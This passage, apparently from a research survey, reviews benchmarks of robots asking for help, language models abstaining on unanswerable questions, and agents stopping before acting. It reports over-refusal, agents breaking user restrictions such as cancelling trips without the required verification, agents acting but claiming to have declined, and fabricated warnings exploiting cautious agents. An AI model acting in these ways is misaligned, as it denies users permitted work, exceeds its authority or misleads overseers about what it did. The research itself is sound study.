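Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, one clear and one ambiguous in each pair. A robot should ask which mug its owner prefers, but seldom needs to ask about things common sense can settle. All the methods performed poorly. This doesn't contradict the conformal guarantee, which a robot can satisfy by asking too often. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the models' internal probabilities are probably a poor measure of uncertainty. The four models they used, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now old.

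KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has a model compare the outcomes with the instruction. The options include "none of the above". If the conformal shortlist contains several options, the robot asks a question in words. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take the controls and later trains on the correction.

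### Asking rules compared

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compare several rules for when the same simulated robot arm should ask for help. The arm consults stored demonstrations, and its helper is a separately trained expert policy. Under the distance rule, the arm asks when the camera image is far from the stored images. Under the low-confidence rule, it asks when its probabilities are spread over many actions. The learned rule uses a model trained on expert demonstrations to predict how far the arm's action will be from the expert's. The figures are averages over four groups of tasks.

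| Asking rule | Tasks completed | Steps on which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 62.8% | 0% |
| Random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| Distance from past data | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| Low confidence | 70.2% | 59.1% |
| Learned rule | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The learned rule did best while asking for help no more often than the random rule. The distance rule also did better than the random rule, but part of that gain may come from asking more often, since Liu and colleagues matched the random rule's frequency only to the learned rule's. When they added the expert's corrections to the stored demonstrations, the agent succeeded more often and asked for help less.

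Another common approach is to train several copies of a policy and ask for help when they disagree. In two tasks on a real robot arm, Yuan and colleagues found that this approach required human intervention on 16% and 26% of steps, compared with 6% and 5% for their own method. The copies may disagree about how to grasp a cup, for example, even when every proposed grasp would work.

Disagreement signals can also fail to flag real danger. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows a simulated drive in which the car in front turned suddenly and the disagreement signal gave no warning. Later the signal triggered a request for help on a bend that the agent was handling well. Cai and colleagues instead use a person's past interventions to predict which actions that person would correct. They report a 40% improvement in human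 takeover cost and learning efficiency over an uncertainty-based method. *INSIGHT* (2025) also trains a model to recognise when a robot needs help, and finds that detailed labels of when help was needed give the most reliable results.

Learned rules therefore have the best record, but they need examples of expert behaviour in advance, which YRC-Bench rules out.

The familiarity detectors in these experiments fall well short of the perfect one that Plaut and colleagues assume in their proofs. But the experiments do not test their algorithm itself, which considers the action the agent proposes, while Deep SVDD and the image-distance rule ignore it. Such detectors might classify a misplaced coin as familiar even if jumping over it is a mistake. The algorithm's test would still need an encoding that includes the coin, and ordinary training did not produce one.

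### Helpers who always answer

The simulated experts in CoinRun, YRC-Bench and the arm experiments by Liu and colleagues can take over for a single step without notice. This may especially inflate the results of asking at random, because a person could supply the right move at random moments only by following the whole game, which would take far more effort than making the moves. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their experts lack human variability and bias, and that the burden of consulting a real expert changes with time and context.

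Counting interventions can also understate how much work a human helper does. In one of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons, a person watched every run and stepped in when necessary, which happened on 6% of steps in the harder task. That is close to the 5% for their own method, but the 6% doesn't include the time the person spent watching.

KnowNo's guarantee also requires the person to choose correctly from the shortlist. If the kitchen robot asks for help in 67% of trials and the person gets one answer in ten wrong, its success rate could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points.

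None of these experiments includes a request for help that goes unanswered. *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that an expert is rarely available at the moment conditions change, and proposes that several copies of a controller retrain on their own consensus instead. This avoids waiting for a person, but if the copies all make the same mistake, retraining on their consensus would reinforce it.

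## Tests of whether language models decline questions they cannot answer

A robot that stops halfway through a task may need someone to finish it, but a language model can abstain from a question by replying that it doesn't know. Researchers test whether models do this by asking them a mix of questions that have answers and questions that don't.

### Kinds of unanswerable question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which a team at Meta released in June 2025, is a test of this sort with 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions. It sorts the questions that call for abstention into six overlapping kinds. The question about the dog comes from *AbstentionBench*, and the others are illustrations.

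| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Unknown answer | What did Homer look like? |
| False premise | Why did Einstein turn down the Nobel Prize? |
| Outdated facts | Who won last week's election? |
| Subjective | Is it wrong to eat meat? |
| Missing information | My dog was prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much should I give her? |
| Unclear intent | How far is it to Springfield? |

The fifth example omits the dog's weight. Asking for it counts as abstaining, because Kirichenko and colleagues accept any reply that expresses uncertainty or points out what makes the question unanswerable.

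Three of AbstentionBench's datasets consist of maths and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. *EARS* (2026) objects that artificially altered questions may not resemble the requests people really make. This objection applies less to AbstentionBench as a whole, because it also includes queries that people typed into search engines.

### Scoring both mistakes

*Recall* is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, so it drops when the model answers a question it should have abstained on. *Precision* is the share of the model's abstentions that are on unanswerable questions, so it drops when the model abstains on a question it should have answered.

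Suppose 40 of 100 questions are unanswerable, and a model abstains on 30 questions, 24 of them unanswerable. Its recall is 24/40, or 60%, and its precision is 24/30, or 80%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), which is 0.69. A model that always abstains has a recall of 100% but a precision of 40%, so its F1 score is 0.57.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) distinguishes abstaining when the right answer is available from answering when it is not. It asks each multiple-choice question in two versions, one that includes the right answer and one that replaces it with another wrong answer. Both versions offer an option to abstain, which is a mistake in the first and the only correct response in the second. The wording of the question does not indicate which version it is.

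### AbstentionBench in mid-2025

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced. They report mainly recall, because precision was generally high. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 abstained about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version.

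Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by an average of 24%. It fell even in maths and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Their working contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers, which were usually definite.

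Letting one of these models reason longer before answering raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for o1 were mixed. In a separate series of models saved at successive training stages, abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

Adding a system prompt, an instruction that the operator places before the conversation, recovered part of the loss. The prompt described when to abstain, and it raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly reducing precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the prompt addresses the underlying weakness. Their scores depend on a small language model that judged whether each reply was an abstention. The judge was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample, so small differences between models mean little.

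### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation consistent with the harm from reasoning training. A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Some hallucinations arise naturally in the first phase of training, when a model learns from text, because it can't work out a fact such as a birthday from general patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this phase.

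Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and a blank score 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average. Any guess that could be right therefore scores better on average than a blank, even a random birthday with one chance in 365. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who choose the model with the highest score therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

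OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last four columns of the table below give each model's total score per 100 questions if each wrong answer loses 0, 1, 3 or 9 points.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Loses 0 | Loses 1 | Loses 3 | Loses 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 | −651 |
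| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 | −212 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it makes almost three times as many errors. With any of the penalties, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores much higher, but a model that always abstained would beat both with a score of zero.

### A stated confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions state the scoring rule and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). By Chow's rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t.

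| Target (t) | Penalty for an error | Value of answering, p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5/0.5 = 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.75/0.25 = 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer at the first two targets and abstain at the third. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for the 0.75 target as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile whenever the model is more than two-thirds sure.

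Kalai and colleagues argue that mainstream benchmarks should take marks off for wrong answers, as some school exams have long done, and should state the penalty. When the penalty is stated, the same model can do well under different scoring rules by adjusting how readily it answers. When it is hidden, a model that often declines to answer scores better under some rules, and a model that rarely declines scores better under others.

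In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of an earlier paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree.

Under ordinary scoring, the remedy reduced accuracy in all four models, for example from 49% to 42% in GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the remedy raised all four models' scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30 per question. Stating the penalty also helped without the remedy, raising GPT-5's score to 0.18 from 0.05 when the penalty was hidden.

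The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better to abstain on every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence target when they ask a question, so a model that does well on tests that state one may still misjudge how cautious to be in ordinary use. The scoring also treats all errors alike and makes no provision for hedged answers such as "probably in autumn".

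### How models of 2026 score

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a widely reported benchmark, does penalise errors. It tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software, and scores a model by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. When the benchmark appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13.

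Scores rose quickly in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro led one leaderboard with 33, and GPT-6 Astra led a later one from Artificial Analysis with 44. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 67. The October revision removed questions that most models could already answer, so an easier test can't explain the rise.

Much of the improvement comes from greater knowledge rather than better abstention. The table separates the two for three models whose score and accuracy are both available. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

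| Model | Right | Score | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

Even the leading model therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%, but a low rate alone proves little, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. On an earlier leaderboard, a model with about a billion parameters had the lowest rate, at 1%.

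Some recent models abstain too much. *EarthRecord* (November 2026) tests models on changes in satellite images, which they can look up with tools. Most models recognised the questions that the images could not settle, and ten abstained in at least 30 of 36 attempts at these. But on answerable questions that needed a map, GPT-6 Astra abstained 59% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-6 Sol. Across the wider group of questions about recognising what an image shows, Astra usually abstained after two or three tool calls and without viewing an image. It abstained on 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

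Whether Astra was too cautious depends on the penalty for an error. On the map questions, it was right 98% of the time when it answered, compared with 78% for Sol. Out of 100 questions, Astra would get about 41 right and 1 wrong, while Sol would get about 72 right and 20 wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point, Sol scores higher when an error loses 1 point (51 to 40), but Astra scores higher when an error loses 3 (38 to 11). Their scores are equal when an error loses about 1.6 points. *EarthRecord* counts a needless abstention as a wrong answer, which favours Sol.

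### Signs of unanswerability inside the model

A model may answer an unanswerable question because it has missed the flaw, or because it has detected the flaw but not acted on it. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (August 2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues found evidence of the second problem in five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models maths problems that had been made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key fact, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

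The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of these problems. On the rest, they either invented what was missing or kept reasoning until they ran out of space. Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at intervals and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of space, it correctly abstained at one of these interruptions.

They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the activations contain information about whether a problem is solvable, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned to detect traces of how the problems were altered, since it was trained on the same kind of problem.

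When the probe indicates that a problem is unsolvable, the system steers the model towards abstaining. In the weakest model, abstention on unsolvable problems rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on solvable ones fell from 62% to 61%. In the strongest, abstention rose from 54% to 78%, and accuracy fell from 67% to 65%.

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) changes models' activations by adding or subtracting a pattern associated with abstention. Adding it made four of five models abstain on 94% to 99% of answerable questions. Subtracting it made all five give direct answers to 78% to 92% of unanswerable ones. The pattern thus controls whether a model abstains, but it can't be a reliable sign of whether a question has an answer, because changing it altered the models' behavior on both kinds of question.

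Outside developers often can't see a model's activations. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead count phrases such as "impossible to determine" in the written reasoning, and stop the model when they become too frequent. The system can then abstain or ask the user for clarification.

One version of the limit comes from conformal prediction, the method behind KnowNo's shortlists. The designer records the highest frequency that these phrases reach in each of a set of solvable problems, then chooses what share of such problems the system may stop by mistake. This requires no examples of unanswerable questions, which is useful because nobody can list every way a question might be flawed. But the guarantee covers only needless stops on problems from the same source. It doesn't cover how many unanswerable questions the method will catch.

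### Training models to abstain

An obvious way to apply the scoring argument to training is to give a model a reward of 1 for a right answer, c for abstaining, and 0 for an error, where c is between 0 and 1. This is another form of the confidence target, with c in place of t. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, show that standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, can fail badly with these rewards.

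The model learns by comparing the rewards of several attempts at the same problem. Early in training it solves few problems, so abstaining earns more than trying and becomes more common. Once the model abstains on almost every attempt, almost all the rewards are equal, and comparing them no longer pushes it back towards solving problems. In a maze task with a safe exit, the learner always took the exit by the end of training for every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards, and almost never took it when c was 0.1.

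Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each problem:

(1 − c) · log(probability of success) + c · log(1 − probability of error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model away from constant abstention.

The formula also still rewards some guessing. Suppose a model would solve a problem in a share p of its attempts and can't tell which attempts will succeed. If p is at least c, the model maximizes the formula by always trying, as it would under Chow's rule. If p is lower, the model maximizes the formula by trying with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p), whereas under Chow's rule it would always abstain. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.2, it maximizes the formula by trying a quarter of the time.

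Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems at five levels of caution, each signalled by a sentence such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the model answered 79.1% wrongly at the least cautious level and 8.9% wrongly at the most cautious (c = 0.8). The share it answered correctly fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

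That is a large improvement, but the cautious model still guessed too often by its own standard. It can't have solved more than about 18% of the problems, because the bold model solved at most 21%. When c is 0.8, one error cancels four right answers, so with errors on 8.9% of the problems, the cautious model scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

Rewarding caution can increase success. In the game Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, a model trained with c = 0.5 won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained only to win won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safe kept the model in positions from which it could still win.

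The training used only maths problems, but its effect carried over to AbstentionBench. The F1 score was 0.472 with c = 0.2 and 0.677 with c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size. Reinforcement learning on maths damaged abstention in the models of 2025, but these results suggest it need not do so if the reward gives abstention some value. Arora and colleagues tested this only on small models, and did not try it on agentic coding or other long tasks.

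## Tests of whether language-model agents stop before acting

A language-model agent is a model connected to tools, such as an email account or a booking system. Its mistakes can take effect before anyone reads its reply, whereas a user can still check or ignore a bad answer from a chatbot that should have abstained.

The reason to stop may also become visible only after an agent has started. An agent told to clear out a folder may not learn that the files are under a legal hold until it opens the folder. By then it may have taken an irreversible step, and stopping may no longer be a safe default. For example, an agent that stops after cancelling one flight but before booking another leaves the traveller without a flight.

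Most benchmarks for agents count only completed tasks, so they reward guessing, as most tests of factual questions do. *Designing for Doubt*, by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, cites graders for web agents that give the same score of zero to an agent that abstains and one that leaks a user's credit card details.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents abstain when they should and act otherwise, using 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other task is the same except for a single change to the request, the data or the tools, which gives the agent a reason to abstain. Abstaining here means refusing or asking the user a question, without having carried out the action at stake.

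The tasks run in 42 sandboxes, which are simulated workplaces with their own files, bookings or bank accounts. Each sandbox has 3 to 29 tools. Some tools only look up or verify information, while others change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file.

In 131 of the pairs, the user wants the agent to change something, and a log of tool calls shows whether it did. In the other 132, the user only wants a report. A separate language model, GPT-5.4, reads the agent's final reply and judges whether the agent abstained. When the task is to change something, the agent passes only if the log and the judge's verdict both show that it behaved correctly.

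The main score is *paired accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. Each pair has one task where the agent should act and one where it should abstain, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability p gets both tasks right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The table lists the eight scenarios. The last column gives the average across the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, calculated from their results for each model.

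| Scenario | Example | Where the reason appears | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record", with no patient named | request | 51% |
| Ambiguous request | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive or delete | request | 39% |
| Conflicting instructions | Book the same cabin class and a different one | request | 33% |
| High stakes | Post the user's salary to a company channel | request | 36% |
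| Missing tool | Send a Slack message with only email tools | list of tools | 67% |
| Tool failure | The only tool for a necessary step returns errors | midway | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 pm, but the calendar says 3 pm | midway | 28% |
| Emerging risk | Files to be deleted turn out to carry a "do not delete" label | midway | 55% |

The kind of problem mattered more than when it appeared. Agents did best when a tool was missing or broken and worst when two pieces of information contradicted each other. They did not do significantly better when the reason to stop was visible from the start than when it appeared midway.

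### Acting well and abstaining well

The 17 models are six from OpenAI (ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5), three from Anthropic, two from Google and six open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer models since these tests, so the scores apply to the agents of spring 2026.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Paired accuracy |
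|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Mean of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, are tied. Gemini passed 35 pairs that Opus failed, and Opus passed 36 that Gemini failed. Opus was the only model that did better at abstaining than at acting.

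A low score for abstaining can mean that a model can't distinguish tasks where it should abstain from tasks where it should act, or that it can but acts too readily. Liu and colleagues separate these explanations with signal detection theory, a method for comparing correct alarms with false ones. According to the judge's verdicts, GPT-5.5 abstained on about 66% of the tasks where it should have and 9% of those where it shouldn't have, while Opus abstained on about 80% and 19%. By this method, the two models are almost equally good at telling the tasks apart, so the main difference is that Opus stops on less evidence. Some models do differ in this ability, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring about twice as high on it as GPT-4o.

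Models that got better at completing tasks did not always get better at abstaining. GPT-5.5 was right more often than GPT-5 when it should have acted (87% against 75%), but less often when it should have abstained (61% against 70%). The same happened between two releases of DeepSeek's model. Agents also abstained correctly slightly less often on tasks where a mistake would change something (58.5%) than on tasks that asked only for a report (61.8%).

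### Abstention declared after the act

Comparing the log with the reply gives four possible outcomes for a task on which the agent should abstain.

| Outcome | Agent withholds the action | Reply abstains | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful abstention | yes | yes | 59.9% |
| Silent stop | yes | no | 17.8% |
| No abstention | no | no | 19.7% |
| Abstention after the act | no | yes | 2.6% |

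Only the first outcome counts as a pass. Liu and colleagues count silent stops as failures because they give the user nothing to act on. This standard is reasonable for a useful assistant, but a silent stop does no direct damage. If silent stops counted as passes, the best paired accuracy would be 74.7%. The 22.3% of runs in the last two rows are more relevant to irreparable errors, although in some of them the agent only delivered a report it should have withheld.

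In the rarest outcome, the agent acted but told the user it had declined. This may also be the most dangerous, because the user has no reason to check for damage or try to reverse it. It occurred in 115 runs, including about one in ten of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks where it could change something and should have abstained, and a slightly smaller share of GPT-5.2's. In one case, both models acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and then posted $500 transfers anyway.

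In the cancelled-flight case, a user asks the agent to cancel a booking and make a new one, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the old flight and only then pointed out the contradiction. Their replies read like proper abstentions, but the runs fail because the log records a cancellation. The contradiction was in the request, so the agents could have raised it before using any tool.

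Liu and colleagues also describe a version in which the request makes sense. The user wants to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, but no suitable seat is available. The agent can't know this until it checks. Checking before cancelling lets it stop with the old booking intact, but if it cancels first, the traveller is left without a flight, even if the agent then explains clearly what went wrong.

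### Going ahead after seeing the reason

Liu and colleagues examined 1,637 runs of tasks in which the reason to stop appears midway, and located the moment in each run when the reason first became visible. The agent abstained in 62.6% of the runs and failed to in the rest. It went ahead after the reason had appeared in a tool's output in 27.6% of all runs, never came across the reason in 8.6%, and acted before the reason could have been visible in 1.2%.

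Of the failures, 74% came after the agent had seen the reason to stop, and only 3% came from acting too early. Agents therefore rarely failed because they discovered the reason too late, which is what makes stopping hard in theory. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the GPT-5 models failed to find the reason in at most about 3% of runs, compared with between 8% and 20% for the other models, which apparently didn't look around enough.

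Some agents recognised a restriction and still broke it. GPT-5.4 described a file as confidential and embargoed, said it would write only an internal-style analysis, and then produced the protected content. In another task, the user told the agent not to cancel a trip unless a verification tool confirmed the traveller's identity, and the tool returned only errors. GPT-5 called the tool four times and refused to cancel, while GPT-5.5 called it five times and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the tool. It read the user's account, treated that as verification and cancelled.

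Liu and colleagues conclude that most of these failures reflect a failure to comply rather than a lack of awareness. The evidence for this is weaker than the 74% suggests, because "seen" means only that the information was in a tool's output. In one task, location records put a user at two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, and none of the models examined treated this as an error in the data. They may not have calculated the speed. It is also debatable whether they were wrong, since 7 km in ten minutes is 42 km/h, an ordinary speed for a car, and some of them suggested that the user was in transit.

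### How promptly agents stop

An agent that eventually stops may still waste many steps, and each extra step is another chance to do damage. *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, June 2026) measures this delay using more than 28,000 tasks and 13 agent systems. The tasks involve shopping on a simulated website, working at a command line, and answering questions adapted from AbstentionBench. Some are impossible, for example because the shop doesn't stock the item or the computer lacks a required file.

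*Timely recall* is the share of impossible tasks on which the agent stops as soon as the evidence allows, and *eventual recall* is the share on which it stops at any point. On the shopping tasks, the best agent had a timely recall of 26.7% and an eventual recall of 83.2%. In command-line tests with the small model GPT-5.4-mini, the best timely recall was 21.6%. Larger models were more likely to stop eventually, but they did not stop much sooner.

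These results seem to conflict with AgentAbstain, where agents that abstained midway made on average only 0.5 to 2.7 more tool calls after the reason to abstain appeared. But the stricter measure used here counts a stop as late after a single unnecessary call, while the AgentAbstain average excludes every run in which the agent failed to stop. It is also harder to conclude that a shop doesn't sell an item than to notice an error message, because another search might still find the item. A few extra searches do little harm, and a late stop is dangerous only if one of the extra steps is irreversible.

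Luo and colleagues also tried to teach agents to stop sooner without retraining them. In their method, CONVOLVE, a model reviews 20 complete shopping runs and writes rules for recognising a hopeless task. The agent reads these rules before it starts. Timely recall rose from 26.7% to 57.4%, and eventual recall reached 100%. However, recall doesn't measure needless abstentions, which the researchers found become more common as an agent takes more turns.

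### Letting agents quit

Telling an agent that it may stop is a simpler remedy. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, including Plaut, tested this on 12 models in 144 scenarios in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025). The scenarios come from ToolEmu, a test in which one language model simulates the agent's tools and makes risky situations more likely. The user means no harm but leaves out something important. For example, one user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access to a building for a delivery, without enough detail to identify the right person.

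Each model worked under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

Permission to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17 points. The strict instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table shows the effect of the strict instruction on four of the models.

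| Model | Runs in which it quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 makes the trade-off between safety and helpfulness look slightly better than it was for the models that responded most. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. The six open-weight models rarely quit, except for one small Qwen model, and their helpfulness rose slightly.

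Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness, partly because its helpfulness score without the instruction about quitting was only 1.05 out of 3. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. That is plausible for these scenarios, but each contains a hidden risk. Without matching tasks that are safe to complete, the experiment can't show how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon ordinary work.

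### Checks that pause an agent

Instructions work only if the model follows them. *Designing for Doubt* proposes checks in the software between the model and its tools, so that the model can't skip them. A check blocks the next action, identifies what is missing and directs the agent to a specific remedy, after which the task can continue. The paper calls this kind of pause *informed abstention*.

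The agent's response depends on what it lacks. If a request leaves out something the tool needs, the agent asks for it. For example, if it is told to give Sarah a $500 bonus and the company employs two Sarahs, it asks which one. If the agent can't confirm the state of the system, such as whether a server has restarted, it makes one limited check. If it lacks authority for a major step, it states exactly what it is about to do and asks for approval. When these measures fail, the agent defers to a person and passes on a record of what it tried and what remains to be decided.

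Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested a version of these checks on seven models, using simulated tasks in personnel management and computer operations. One check looks for missing fields, another repeatedly tests the state of the system, and a third uses a separate language model to decide whether the user has approved the action. The tests included 120 hazardous cases, where the agent should pause, and 24 safe ones, where the user had already clearly approved the action. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of hazardous cases in which the agent stopped, and the second is the share of safe cases it completed.

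| Model | No safety policy | Written instructions | Checks outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 approved tasks with written instructions but 22 with the checks, which also stopped more of the hazardous cases. Across all seven models, the checks stopped between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous cases. The paper attributes most of the remaining cases to agents that refused without calling a tool, which left the checks nothing to block or record, so these cases may have been harmless.

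The gain in completed tasks is less certain. The instructions for agents with the checks also included a sentence against asking again about an action the user had already approved. The other conditions lacked this sentence, which may account for much of the improvement. The 24 safe cases also appear to be variations on only four originals. The scores record whether an agent stopped, but not whether the question or handover that followed solved the problem.

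### Agents that stop too often

The results for approved tasks show the opposite failure, *over-refusal*, in which a model declines a harmless request. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, note that safety training often causes it in chatbots. Agents also over-refuse. In the first column of the table, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete about seven in ten approved tasks, although its instructions were to proceed efficiently and not delay. In AgentAbstain, Claude Opus 4.7 asked for a customer's account number when the order number it already had was enough.

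Liu and colleagues tested how much a cautious instruction affects whether models stop before acting. They told three models to check that each request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask if it was not.

| Model | Right when it should act | Right when it should abstain | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% → 85% | 44% → 75% | 40% → 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87% → 88% | 43% → 67% | 37% → 58% |
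| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% → 56% | 79% → 93% | 59% → 51% |

The instruction helped the two models that had acted too readily, and Gemini 3 Flash beat the best score from the main test. The instruction was written with knowledge of the eight scenarios, so this gain may be larger than a developer could expect elsewhere. A vaguer one-sentence version produced about two-thirds of the gain in Gemini and half in DeepSeek. Opus was already cautious, and with the full instruction it abstained on 41% of the tasks it should have completed.

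Needless stops matter more in ordinary use than in a benchmark where half of the tasks call for abstention. If only 100 of 10,000 requests called for it, an agent with Opus's original error rates would stop correctly on 79 of them and needlessly on about 1,860 others. There would probably be fewer needless stops in practice, because AgentAbstain's safe tasks closely resemble its unsafe ones and most everyday requests don't. But people who see mostly false alarms may start to approve everything.

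Caution can also be exploited. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) found that agents told to put caution first more often withheld legitimate work after they encountered fabricated warnings.

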